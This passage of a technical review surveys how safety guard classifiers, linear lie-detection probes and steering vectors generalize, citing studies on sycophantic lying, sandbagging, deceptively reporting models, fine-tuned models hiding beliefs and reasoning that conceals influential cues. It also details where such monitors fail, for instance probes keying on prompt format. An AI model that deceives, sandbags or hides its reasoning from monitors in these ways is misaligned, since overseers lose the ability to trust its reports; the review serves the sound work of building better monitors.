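Agents add another difficulty, because the same harm can now appear in a chat, in a log of an agent's actions or in messages between agents. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several of these formats, then trained a small guard model to represent all versions of a case similarly. The training data included no written policies.

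They tested the guard on three benchmarks. ATBench contains logs of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench pairs an agent's actions with a written policy, and DynaBench does the same with conversations. F1 rose from 9.8% to 66.4% on ATBench, from 4.3% to 64.8% on PolicyGuardBench and from 56.7% to 74.9% on DynaBench. Much of what looked like an inability to recognize harm was therefore an inability to cope with the format. (If half of a test set is unsafe, though, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7%, and Pham and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates.)

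Adding examples with written policies to the training data then raised the score on PolicyGuardBench from 64.78% to 70.26%, but only from 66.40% to 66.54% on ATBench and from 74.93% to 75.32% on DynaBench. The policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so its gain partly reflects familiarity with similar policies. The DynaBench result is more informative because that benchmark also requires a guard to apply a written policy, and training on PolicyGuardBench's policies hardly helped.

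Guards built for one format generalized even worse. PolicyGuard-4B, trained on policy violations by agents, scored 87.6% on PolicyGuardBench but 7.1% on ATBench.

Existing tests provide little evidence of how well guards handle truly new policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) points out that DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which concern instruction following more than safety. *LPG* (2026) turned two ordinary safety benchmarks into policy tests by adding a list of rules to each example. The rules came from the benchmarks' categories, and the list for an unsafe example always included the rule it broke. A guard already able to detect those categories could do well without using the list.

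### Tests of gpt-oss-safeguard and CourtGuard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a reasoning model that classifies text under whatever policy the user provides. OpenAI tested it by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. This measure is strict, since a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only about 47% if its errors were independent.

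*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses general models without further training. The system finds the passages of a policy most relevant to a chatbot's response. One copy of the model generates arguments that the response is harmful and another generates a defense, usually for two rounds. A third then rates the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 is borderline, and anything lower is safe.

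In a test far from ordinary safety topics, CourtGuard judged 100 Wikipedia edits using Wikipedia's rules on vandalism in place of its usual policy. It got 90% right, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, while gpt-oss-20b, the model underlying both, got 86%. A difference of four edits could easily be chance. The underlying model's high score also suggests that it had already learned much of what counts as vandalism, probably in pretraining.

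CourtGuard also judged 33 privacy and intellectual property cases, using European data protection and copyright law as its policy. A legal expert agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). This is encouraging after LEG's trouble with copyright, since the law can supply part of what a prompt leaves out. But the expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts instead of judging the cases independently, which may have raised the agreement. No other guard was tested on these cases.

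### What a written policy buys, and what it costs

The clearest advantage of a guard that reads a written policy is that an operator can change the rules without collecting new examples. Suleymanov and colleagues describe, for example, a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but forbid diagnoses. A guard trained to flag all medical questions would block both, and the company would have to retrain it. With a policy-reading guard, the company can write the distinction into the policy and check which rule the guard cites.

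Reading a policy does not consistently make classifiers more accurate on familiar harms. In the CourtGuard study, WildGuard, which uses a fixed list of harms, averaged 86% across eight benchmarks, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads a policy, averaged 82%. But gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher, 91.9% to 88.5%, on a set of attacks that people had labeled according to the same safety standard its prompt followed. A written policy seems to help most when the correct labels depend on it. According to TechInformed, OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on many labeled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

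A policy also has to mention the harm. SingGuard may label dangerous content safe if no active rule covers it, because its task is to apply the rules it receives. Broader policies reduce the problem. CourtGuard's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.7% when Suleymanov and colleagues added OpenAI's usage policies to the single standard it had been using. For a harm nobody anticipated, a general sense of "unsafe" like LEG's could work better, as it did for violence and fraud.

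Reasoning about a policy also takes more computation. LEG's middle-sized version needs about 8 milliseconds per prompt on a fast chip, whereas CourtGuard writes five texts for a two-round decision. OpenAI therefore recommends running lightweight filters and calling the reasoning model only for selected cases. In its hybrid mode, SingGuard gives a one-word verdict first and reasons about the rules only if its confidence in that verdict is low.

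Both arrangements rely on a quick first judgment to pick out the difficult cases, and that judgment is least reliable on new rules and formats. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. Every public guard they tested had a gap of more than 30 percentage points on at least one of their three benchmarks. A guard that is confident but wrong about a new rule would skip the reasoning step.

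## Does a probe trained on one kind of lie detect others?

A lie can have the same words as an honest answer. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know, and a guard model that reads only the text can't distinguish the two cases. A probe uses the model's activations, which may differ between them. Developers want to train a probe on lies that are easy to produce, such as false statements about geography, and have it catch lies that nobody has collected yet, such as an agent hiding a failure from its supervisor.

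### How to fit a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labeled statements and records its activations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly used Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model with 8,192 activations per layer at each position in the text. For most statements, the user's message was "Please tell me a fact", and the researchers filled in the model's reply with a true or false claim. They averaged the layer-33 activations over the reply, which gave one vector hᵢ per statement.

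Logistic regression then finds the weights w and offset b that minimize

loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖², where pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part of the loss is small when the probe gives true statements probabilities near 1 and false ones probabilities near 0. The second part penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of individual statements.

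Most of the datasets had about 1,200 statements, far fewer than the probe's 8,192 weights. Many different sets of weights can therefore separate the true statements from the false ones, and only some of those sets reflect truth.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
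- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (a description of an action, followed by a verdict that it is or isn't wrong)

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and math questions to find out what it believed. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user favored the model's original answer.

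In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies.

Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples of its own type. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths reached 0.99 on empirical ones. But on the two lying datasets, the truth-type probes scored only about 0.55, barely above chance. Probes trained on the lying datasets also failed to transfer to the truth types. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truths, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. The expectation-inverted probe had learned from data in which true statements were labeled "lie", so it tended to rank true and false statements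 in the wrong order.

Transfer among the five types may be slightly weaker than these results suggest. Gemini wrote the claims for four of the types and created false versions in the same few ways, such as adding "not" or changing a number. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and other settings that gave the best transfer among these types. The ethical statements are a better test because they came from a separate dataset and had a different format.

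The expectation-inverted result depends partly on what counts as a lie. A perfect detector of literally false statements would score 0 on that dataset because the labels reverse literal truth. A perfect detector of violated expectations would score 1. The ordinary truth probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they didn't consistently track either literal falsehood or violated expectations once the prompt asked for dishonesty.

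### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on one domain often fails to find it.

An invented example with two activations shows how a probe can fail in a new domain. In domain A, true statements are centered on (1, 3) and false ones on (−1, −3). In domain B, true statements are centered on (1, −3) and false ones on (−1, 3). The first activation is higher for true statements in both domains, while the second gives a stronger signal that reverses between them. A probe trained on A might use the weights (1, 3). In B, it would score the average true statement 1 − 9 = −8 and the average false one +8, so it would rank them backward. Training on both domains cancels the weight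 on the second activation and leaves the weights (1, 0), which work in both.

Ying and colleagues looked for general directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, training another on what remained, and repeating this. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked in many domains. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they could still train accurate probes for single domains, but these performed close to chance on other domains. They concluded that directions range from universal to specific to one domain, with most falling in between.

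The joint probe doesn't solve a developer's problem, because it was trained on labeled examples of every kind of lie in the test. It may also combine several specialized directions instead of using one general direction for truth. A more useful test trains a probe on many kinds of lies and tests it on a kind that was left out. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with six datasets and the same Llama model. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other five, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Without one especially difficult dataset, the averages were 0.758 and 0.915. Training on more kinds of lies helped probes detect kinds that weren't in their training data, though part of the gain may have come from the larger number of examples.

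### What chat training changes

Sycophantic lies may be hard to detect partly because of the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying. The probes scored 0.74 on the pretrained versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 on their respective chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation between sycophantic lying and the other types could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether it causes sycophancy.

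They also tested whether the directions could make a model more truthful. They added each direction to Llama-8B's activations and measured how strongly the model favored correct answers over incorrect ones on 1,024 factual questions. Specialized directions widened the gap in log-probability by an average of 0.05, whereas the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the specialized directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favored. The test also used only factual questions, which may have disadvantaged the general direction because it was trained partly on sycophancy. Still, a direction that detects many kinds of lies isn't necessarily useful for preventing them.

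### Predicting transfer from two directions

The angle between two probes' weight vectors does not reliably predict whether one will work on the other's data. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It treats all 8,192 activations as equally important, although almost all the variation in these datasets lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can therefore differ along thousands of directions in which the data hardly vary and still give nearly the same scores.

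The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by including Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the new setting. Σ records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. For probe directions u and v,

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Suppose u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The plain cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Now suppose the two activations vary independently, the first with variance 9 and the second with variance 1. The numerator of the weighted cosine is 9 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 8. Since uᵀΣu = vᵀΣv = 9 + 1 = 10, the denominator is 10 and the weighted cosine is 0.8. Both probes give the same weight to the activation that varies most, so their scores usually rise and fall together. The weighted cosine is the correlation between their scores on the new data.

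Ying and colleagues found that, across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit to the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test with other models, other layers and a total of 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. R² stayed above 0.93, while the plain cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. They also derived why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are the same size and the scores follow bell curves, then

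AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe, the one trained on the new setting, separates the classes almost perfectly, then

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

The weighted cosine and the AUROC both rise steeply near s = 0 and then flatten out in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. A weighted cosine of 0.8 corresponds to s ≈ 2.67 and an AUROC of about 0.97. The linear fit was worse, with R² falling to 0.79, when the reference probe was the difference between the two classes' average activations, a common shortcut.

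Estimating the covariance matrix requires only unlabeled data from the new setting, but training the reference probe requires labeled data. A developer who has those labels could use them to measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, unless someone can find a good reference direction without labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte propose trying this, and also suggest using the formula to compare steering vectors.

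Al Zami and colleagues tested whether the result carries over to another kind of detector. They asked a model to answer questions in deceptive and honest roles, then subtracted the average activations for the honest roles from those for the deceptive ones. They did this for ten families of questions and tested the ten resulting directions on five datasets of lies. The weighted cosine again predicted transfer better than the plain cosine (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41), but less well than it had for ordinary probes trained on single datasets, where the figures were 0.82 and 0.19. Simply correlating each detector's scores with the correct labels gave 0.93. They point out that when the reference probe is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine comes close to measuring how well the detector itself separates lies from honest answers.

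One finding about broad training did not hold here, since the direction from all ten families together averaged 0.881, worse than the 0.911 from the best single family. Questions that led honest roles to say truthfully that they didn't know something hurt performance the most.

### Limiting what a probe can learn

Removing misleading directions from the activations before training can also improve transfer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model picked which of the activations' principal components, or main directions of variation, to keep. Probes trained on role-playing scenarios were then tested on other forms of deception, including a simulated trader writing a misleading report about insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging.

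For each of the top 100 components, the language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the difference and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to matter in other settings. No component scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained a probe on only those, using no test data.

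When a language model picked the components, AUROC on the insider trading report rose from 0.706 to 0.881. A search that picked components using labeled test data reached 0.929, so the language model's choices closed 78% of the gap. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap to the search's 0.832. Picking the 19 components with the most variation did much worse on both tests. The method seems promising, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one training dataset.

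Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then trained probes on only the three directions that best captured the differences between characters, which improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. Directions from a combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

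The method worked less well in larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues' three-direction probe averaged 0.639, compared with 0.732 for an ordinary probe. They raised the average to 0.916 by adding roles that involve knowing or denying something and using the single direction from honest to deceptive roles. On Qwen2.5-72B, the same changes gave only 0.453, compared with 0.559 for an ordinary probe.

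Even the good result on Llama was partly misleading. One dataset contains lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A direction built from the new roles flagged 88% of these lies, but it also flagged 95% of honest denials. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was mostly detecting the phrase "I do not know". When lies and honest denials had identical text, the main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, within the range of scores for random directions.

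### Perfect transfer with a shared prompt

The same kind of problem can produce a perfect score in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026). Nyoma trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts per subject. Each probe ranked every lie above every honest answer in the other two subjects, an AUROC of 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects.

However, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the game would also have scored 1.000, a problem that Nyoma acknowledges.

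A second experiment varied the format, taking some lies from the fiction game and others from a bluffing game in which the model had to mislead the user. It also used a different probe, which represented each activation vector by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, so that one probe could work on models of different sizes. Average AUROC was 0.873 when only the format changed and 0.821 when the model family changed as well, so some information about deception seems to carry over to a new format. But prompt structure still affected the scores. In an earlier comparison within one format, a probe trained on Qwen scored 0.96 on Phi-3, but close to 0 after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the cause of the drop remains unclear.

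A better test puts true and false answers after the same prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They compared these answers with true ones from the default assistant, first keeping each answer's original prompt, then putting both after the character's prompt. Unlike Ying and colleagues, they counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say, even if it suited the character.

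They suspected that many probes detect whether the model is following instructions. To test this, they asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer "(13)" broke this rule, while the wrong answer "[11]" followed it. The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for three of the eight earlier probes and one new probe.

| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
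|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: similar facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The third did not, but it also failed the brackets test. The new probe's training data included yes/no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. A true answer disobeyed that instruction, so the probe could not use obedience as a sign of honesty. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the data for that purpose. The 0.976 score is more impressive because the training data contained no role-play. The researchers expect that there are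 other misleading features they haven't found. On Gemma 4, for instance, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

A model fine-tuned to lie may not need a prompt that asks for dishonesty. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. In its written reasoning, it states both the belief and the plan to deny it. Evidence of a hidden belief matters because a fine-tuned model might repeat a false statement without believing otherwise, in which case a lie detector would be right not to flag it. Cooney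 and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. Two types of probe and a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. The "Did you lie?" probe did best of the three on trained lies. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

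### One probe or several

A developer could respond to these failures with a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They left out the end of each statement, so the probe had to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They therefore wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies.

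On ten datasets, a probe with generic instructions averaged 0.689 AUROC. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on lies the model told under pressure about facts it knew. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a damaging question. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe for outright lies did not.

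The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues used each dataset's own labels to choose its probe. Still, the probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated test data for each type of deception, so that the right probe was known in advance. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Many probes for different types also gave very similar scores, so they probably relied on a shared signal.

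These results are consistent with the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which had examples from every domain, whereas Natarajan and colleagues' "universal" probe learned from a single pair of instructions. A specialized probe makes sense if a developer knows what kind of deception to expect and can collect realistic examples of it. For unknown kinds, the better evidence favors broad training with prompts that don't reveal the label, since probes trained on five datasets did much better on a sixth than probes trained on one.

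Using several specialized probes at once could catch more kinds of lies, but it also adds false alarms. Five probes that each flag 1% of honest answers could together flag up to 5%. Even a single probe can perform poorly under a strict limit on false alarms. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on the false denials of knowledge, but it caught none of the 139 lies when its cutoff was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

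## Do steering vectors work outside the setting they came from?

A probe only reads a model's activations, while a steering vector changes them. A vector that transfers badly can therefore push the model's behavior in the wrong direction, as well as fail to work in some cases.

Most tests of steering vectors keep the target behavior fixed and change something else, such as the system prompt, question format, task or language. This makes them less demanding than the tests of whether safety classifiers could recognize entirely new harms.

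### From paired examples to a vector

Contrastive activation addition, the most common way to make steering vectors, uses multiple-choice questions. For example, a developer who wants to control how short-sighted a model is might use a question that offers a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week.

1. Run the model on the question with the letter of the short-sighted answer filled in, and record one layer's activations at that letter.
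2. Do the same with the letter of the patient answer.
3. Subtract the patient activations from the short-sighted ones.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred questions and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by a chosen strength, α, and add it to the same layer's activations while the model answers new questions.

For n questions xᵢ, with answers yᵢ⁺ that show the behavior and answers yᵢ⁻ that don't,

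v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

The two runs share the same question, so the subtraction removes most of the question's contribution. The answer letters still differ, so the developer randomizes which letter stands for the short-sighted answer, because v might otherwise mostly represent "answer B".

### Steerability as a slope

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this method on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 datasets, most of which contained 1,000 questions written by a language model. The behaviors included political views, a wish to avoid shutdown and a willingness to adopt more dangerous goals.

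The researchers changed the setting by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or before the user's question. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, one sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans."

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues subtracted the logit of the answer without the behavior from the logit of the answer with it. A difference of 0 means the model gives both answers the same probability, and a difference of 2 means the answer with the behavior is about seven times as likely. They measured the average difference at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the vector's steerability, s.

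To measure transfer from setting A to setting B, they compared the vector from A with a vector made in B:

relative steerability = s(vector from A, tested in B) / s(vector from B, tested in B)

In an invented example, the prompts in setting B say that humans are watching. A vector made from these prompts raises the average logit difference in setting B from 1 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 2. A vector made from ordinary prompts raises it from 1 to 2.5, a slope of 1.5, so its relative steerability is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

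The ratio becomes meaningless when the local vector barely works. If both slopes were 0.1, the ratio would be a perfect 1 even though the transferred vector did almost nothing. Tan and colleagues therefore excluded cases with a local slope below 0.25 when they analyzed what predicts the ratio.

On average, vectors steered less well under changed prompts than under the original ones, especially in Qwen. But behaviors that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly stayed easy (the rank correlation between settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Largely the same behaviors were easy to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77 in the original setting), although the models differ in size, design and training data. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behavior and its examples than on the model.

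### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can look useful on average and still backfire on many questions. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average slope is 1. Tan and colleagues computed a slope for every question in the original setting, before they changed any prompts, and found that nearly half the questions had negative slopes on several datasets.

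The answer format explained part of the variation between questions. For some behaviors the vector worked better when "A" stood for the target answer, and for others when "B" did. Randomizing the letters hadn't prevented this, because it keeps the vector from favoring one letter on average, but the model can still be easier to push toward one letter than the other. Vectors also tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes" rather than "No". On some datasets these biases accounted for much of the variation, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

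The worst results don't seem to come from a badly chosen layer. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets with those results, and found the same layer as before for almost all of them.

### Better transfer where behavior is already similar

To find a predictor of relative steerability, Tan and colleagues also compared the unsteered model's average logit difference in the two settings. Vectors tended to transfer worse when the gap was larger, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. When the model's behavior differed more between two settings, the vectors made in them also tended to point in less similar directions (−0.63 and −0.86).

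This makes steering harder to rely on for safety. A developer would build a vector from tidy examples, then rely on it when a user's prompt has led the model to behave badly. That is when the model's behavior differs most from how it behaved when the vector was built, so the vector is more likely to fall short. Where the model already behaves as it did then, the vector transfers better but has less to correct. The correlations are weak, though, so there are many exceptions, particularly for Llama.

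### Which behaviors have a usable direction

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked whether how well a vector works could be predicted from the activations used to make it. Braun used Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, building each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others.

One predictor was directional agreement. Each pair of answers gives its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun measured the cosine between each difference and the average. In an invented example with two activations, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long but mostly cancel, so they average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average.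 Adding (1, 0) to an input that needs a change of (1, 3) supplies only a small part of that change.

The other predictor was how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. Braun projected all the activations onto the vector's direction and computed d′, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derived a probe's AUROC from the same quantity. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

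Both measures correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. On the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the style of prompt used to build the vectors. On the six least steerable, about half did. The individual differences also partly cancelled when averaged. They were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so these ratios imply that the average cosine between an individual difference and the steering vector was roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors, which is only moderate agreement, and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

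*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), gives a better estimate of how strong the relationship is, using six models and 38 datasets. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it explained a little over half of the variation. The correlation between directional agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models.

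Part of this may be due to vector length. A vector is longer when its examples agree, and a longer vector shifts the activations further at the same α, so it would have a steeper slope even if its direction were no better. This objection applies less to Braun's count of inputs that moved the wrong way, which depends only on the direction of each change. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and steering quality across 50 behaviors. That study didn't divide the size by the spread, so it doesn't directly contradict the other results, but it does suggest that a long vector isn't enough for good steering.

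Braun concludes that some behaviors have no single direction that a constant shift could follow. Tan and colleagues had suggested a possible reason. A dataset that people see as one behavior may cover several that the model represents separately, and the average would then point between them and represent none of them well.

A test with different prompts supports the idea that the problem lies in the behavior. Braun built vectors from seven styles of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and tested them all on plain multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet no style clearly outperformed the others, and a behavior that was hard to steer with one style was usually hard to steer with the rest. Vectors from the six other styles also worked about as well as vectors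 from the style that matched the test, which is fairly encouraging for transfer.

All these predictors measure how well a vector works in roughly the setting that produced it. Performance there correlates with performance in changed settings, so a poor score is a good reason to expect the vector to fail elsewhere too, though a high one doesn't guarantee that it will work with a new prompt.

### Getting a model to mention the hints it uses

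Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a human or another model can check it for signs of trouble. This check works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering vectors to make models more open about these influences.

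The researchers added a cue to multiple-choice questions that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about how to trick the grader, or an unethical insider tip. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the cue. To make a steering vector, they took the average activations for reasoning that mentioned the cue and subtracted the average for reasoning that didn't.

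They separated whether steering works at all in a setting from whether a vector made elsewhere works as well as a local one. Relative steerability also keeps these separate, because its denominator measures how well steering works locally and the ratio measures how much of that effect a transferred vector keeps.

Steering failed in many settings. It had little overall effect on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B. On the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, the results with the professor's suggestion depended on the source of the questions. In the table, hidden cue use is the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning did not mention the cue.

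| Questions | Change in share mentioning the cue | Hidden cue use |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | +0.26 | 0.31 → 0.05 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | +0.10 | 0.33 → 0.23 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +0.06 | 0.39 → 0.37 |

The gain on GPQA could be noise, because its margin of error was 0.09. The gain is the difference between the 22% of answers where steering added a mention of the cue and the 16% where it removed one.

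Steering didn't make the model rely more on the cues, as it might have if the extra mentions came from drawing the model's attention to them. Averaged over the four cues on GPQA, Gemma-3 12B chose the suggested wrong answer 71% of the time without steering and 70% with it.

To test transfer, Nguyen and colleagues built a vector for each of the four cues and tried each vector on all four, using GPQA questions. On Gemma-3 12B, a vector from another cue worked about as well as the matching one. The size of the effect depended on the cue in the test. Matching vectors raised mentions by 0.18 for the insider tip, 0.06 for the professor, 0.04 for the metadata and 0.01 for the grader hint, and vectors from other cues produced much the same pattern.

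Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.87 with the effect of the local vector in the test setting, but at only 0.11 with the transferred vector's effect on its own training cue. When the researchers swapped datasets instead of cues, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22.

The high correlations are somewhat inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues tested the transferred and local vectors on the same questions and compared both with the same unsteered answers. When they used separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets, though halving the sample also adds noise. Most gains in the four-by-four test were so small that equal performance is weak evidence of transfer. The swap between datasets is more convincing, because there was a large effect on MMLU to reproduce. The BBH vector increased mentions on MMLU even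 though it was almost perpendicular to MMLU's own vector, with a cosine of 0.04. As with probes, the plain cosine predicted transfer poorly.

Broader training data made little difference to the steering vectors, although it had clearly helped the probes. A vector built from all four cues raised mentions by 0.08, compared with 0.07 for the matching vectors. Simpler construction methods also did well. The researchers built one vector from template sentences instead of the model's own reasoning, and optimized another to make the model say it would consider the hints in the problem, without naming a particular cue. On MMLU, all four construction methods gave gains between 0.24 and 0.28.

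These results look better for transfer than those of Tan and colleagues, but the settings also differed less from one another. Every test paired a question with a misleading cue, the goal was always for the model to mention the cue, and no prompt told it to do the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues also steered at a different layer for each dataset, so some of the advantage on MMLU could come from the choice of layer.

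### Vectors from another format or language

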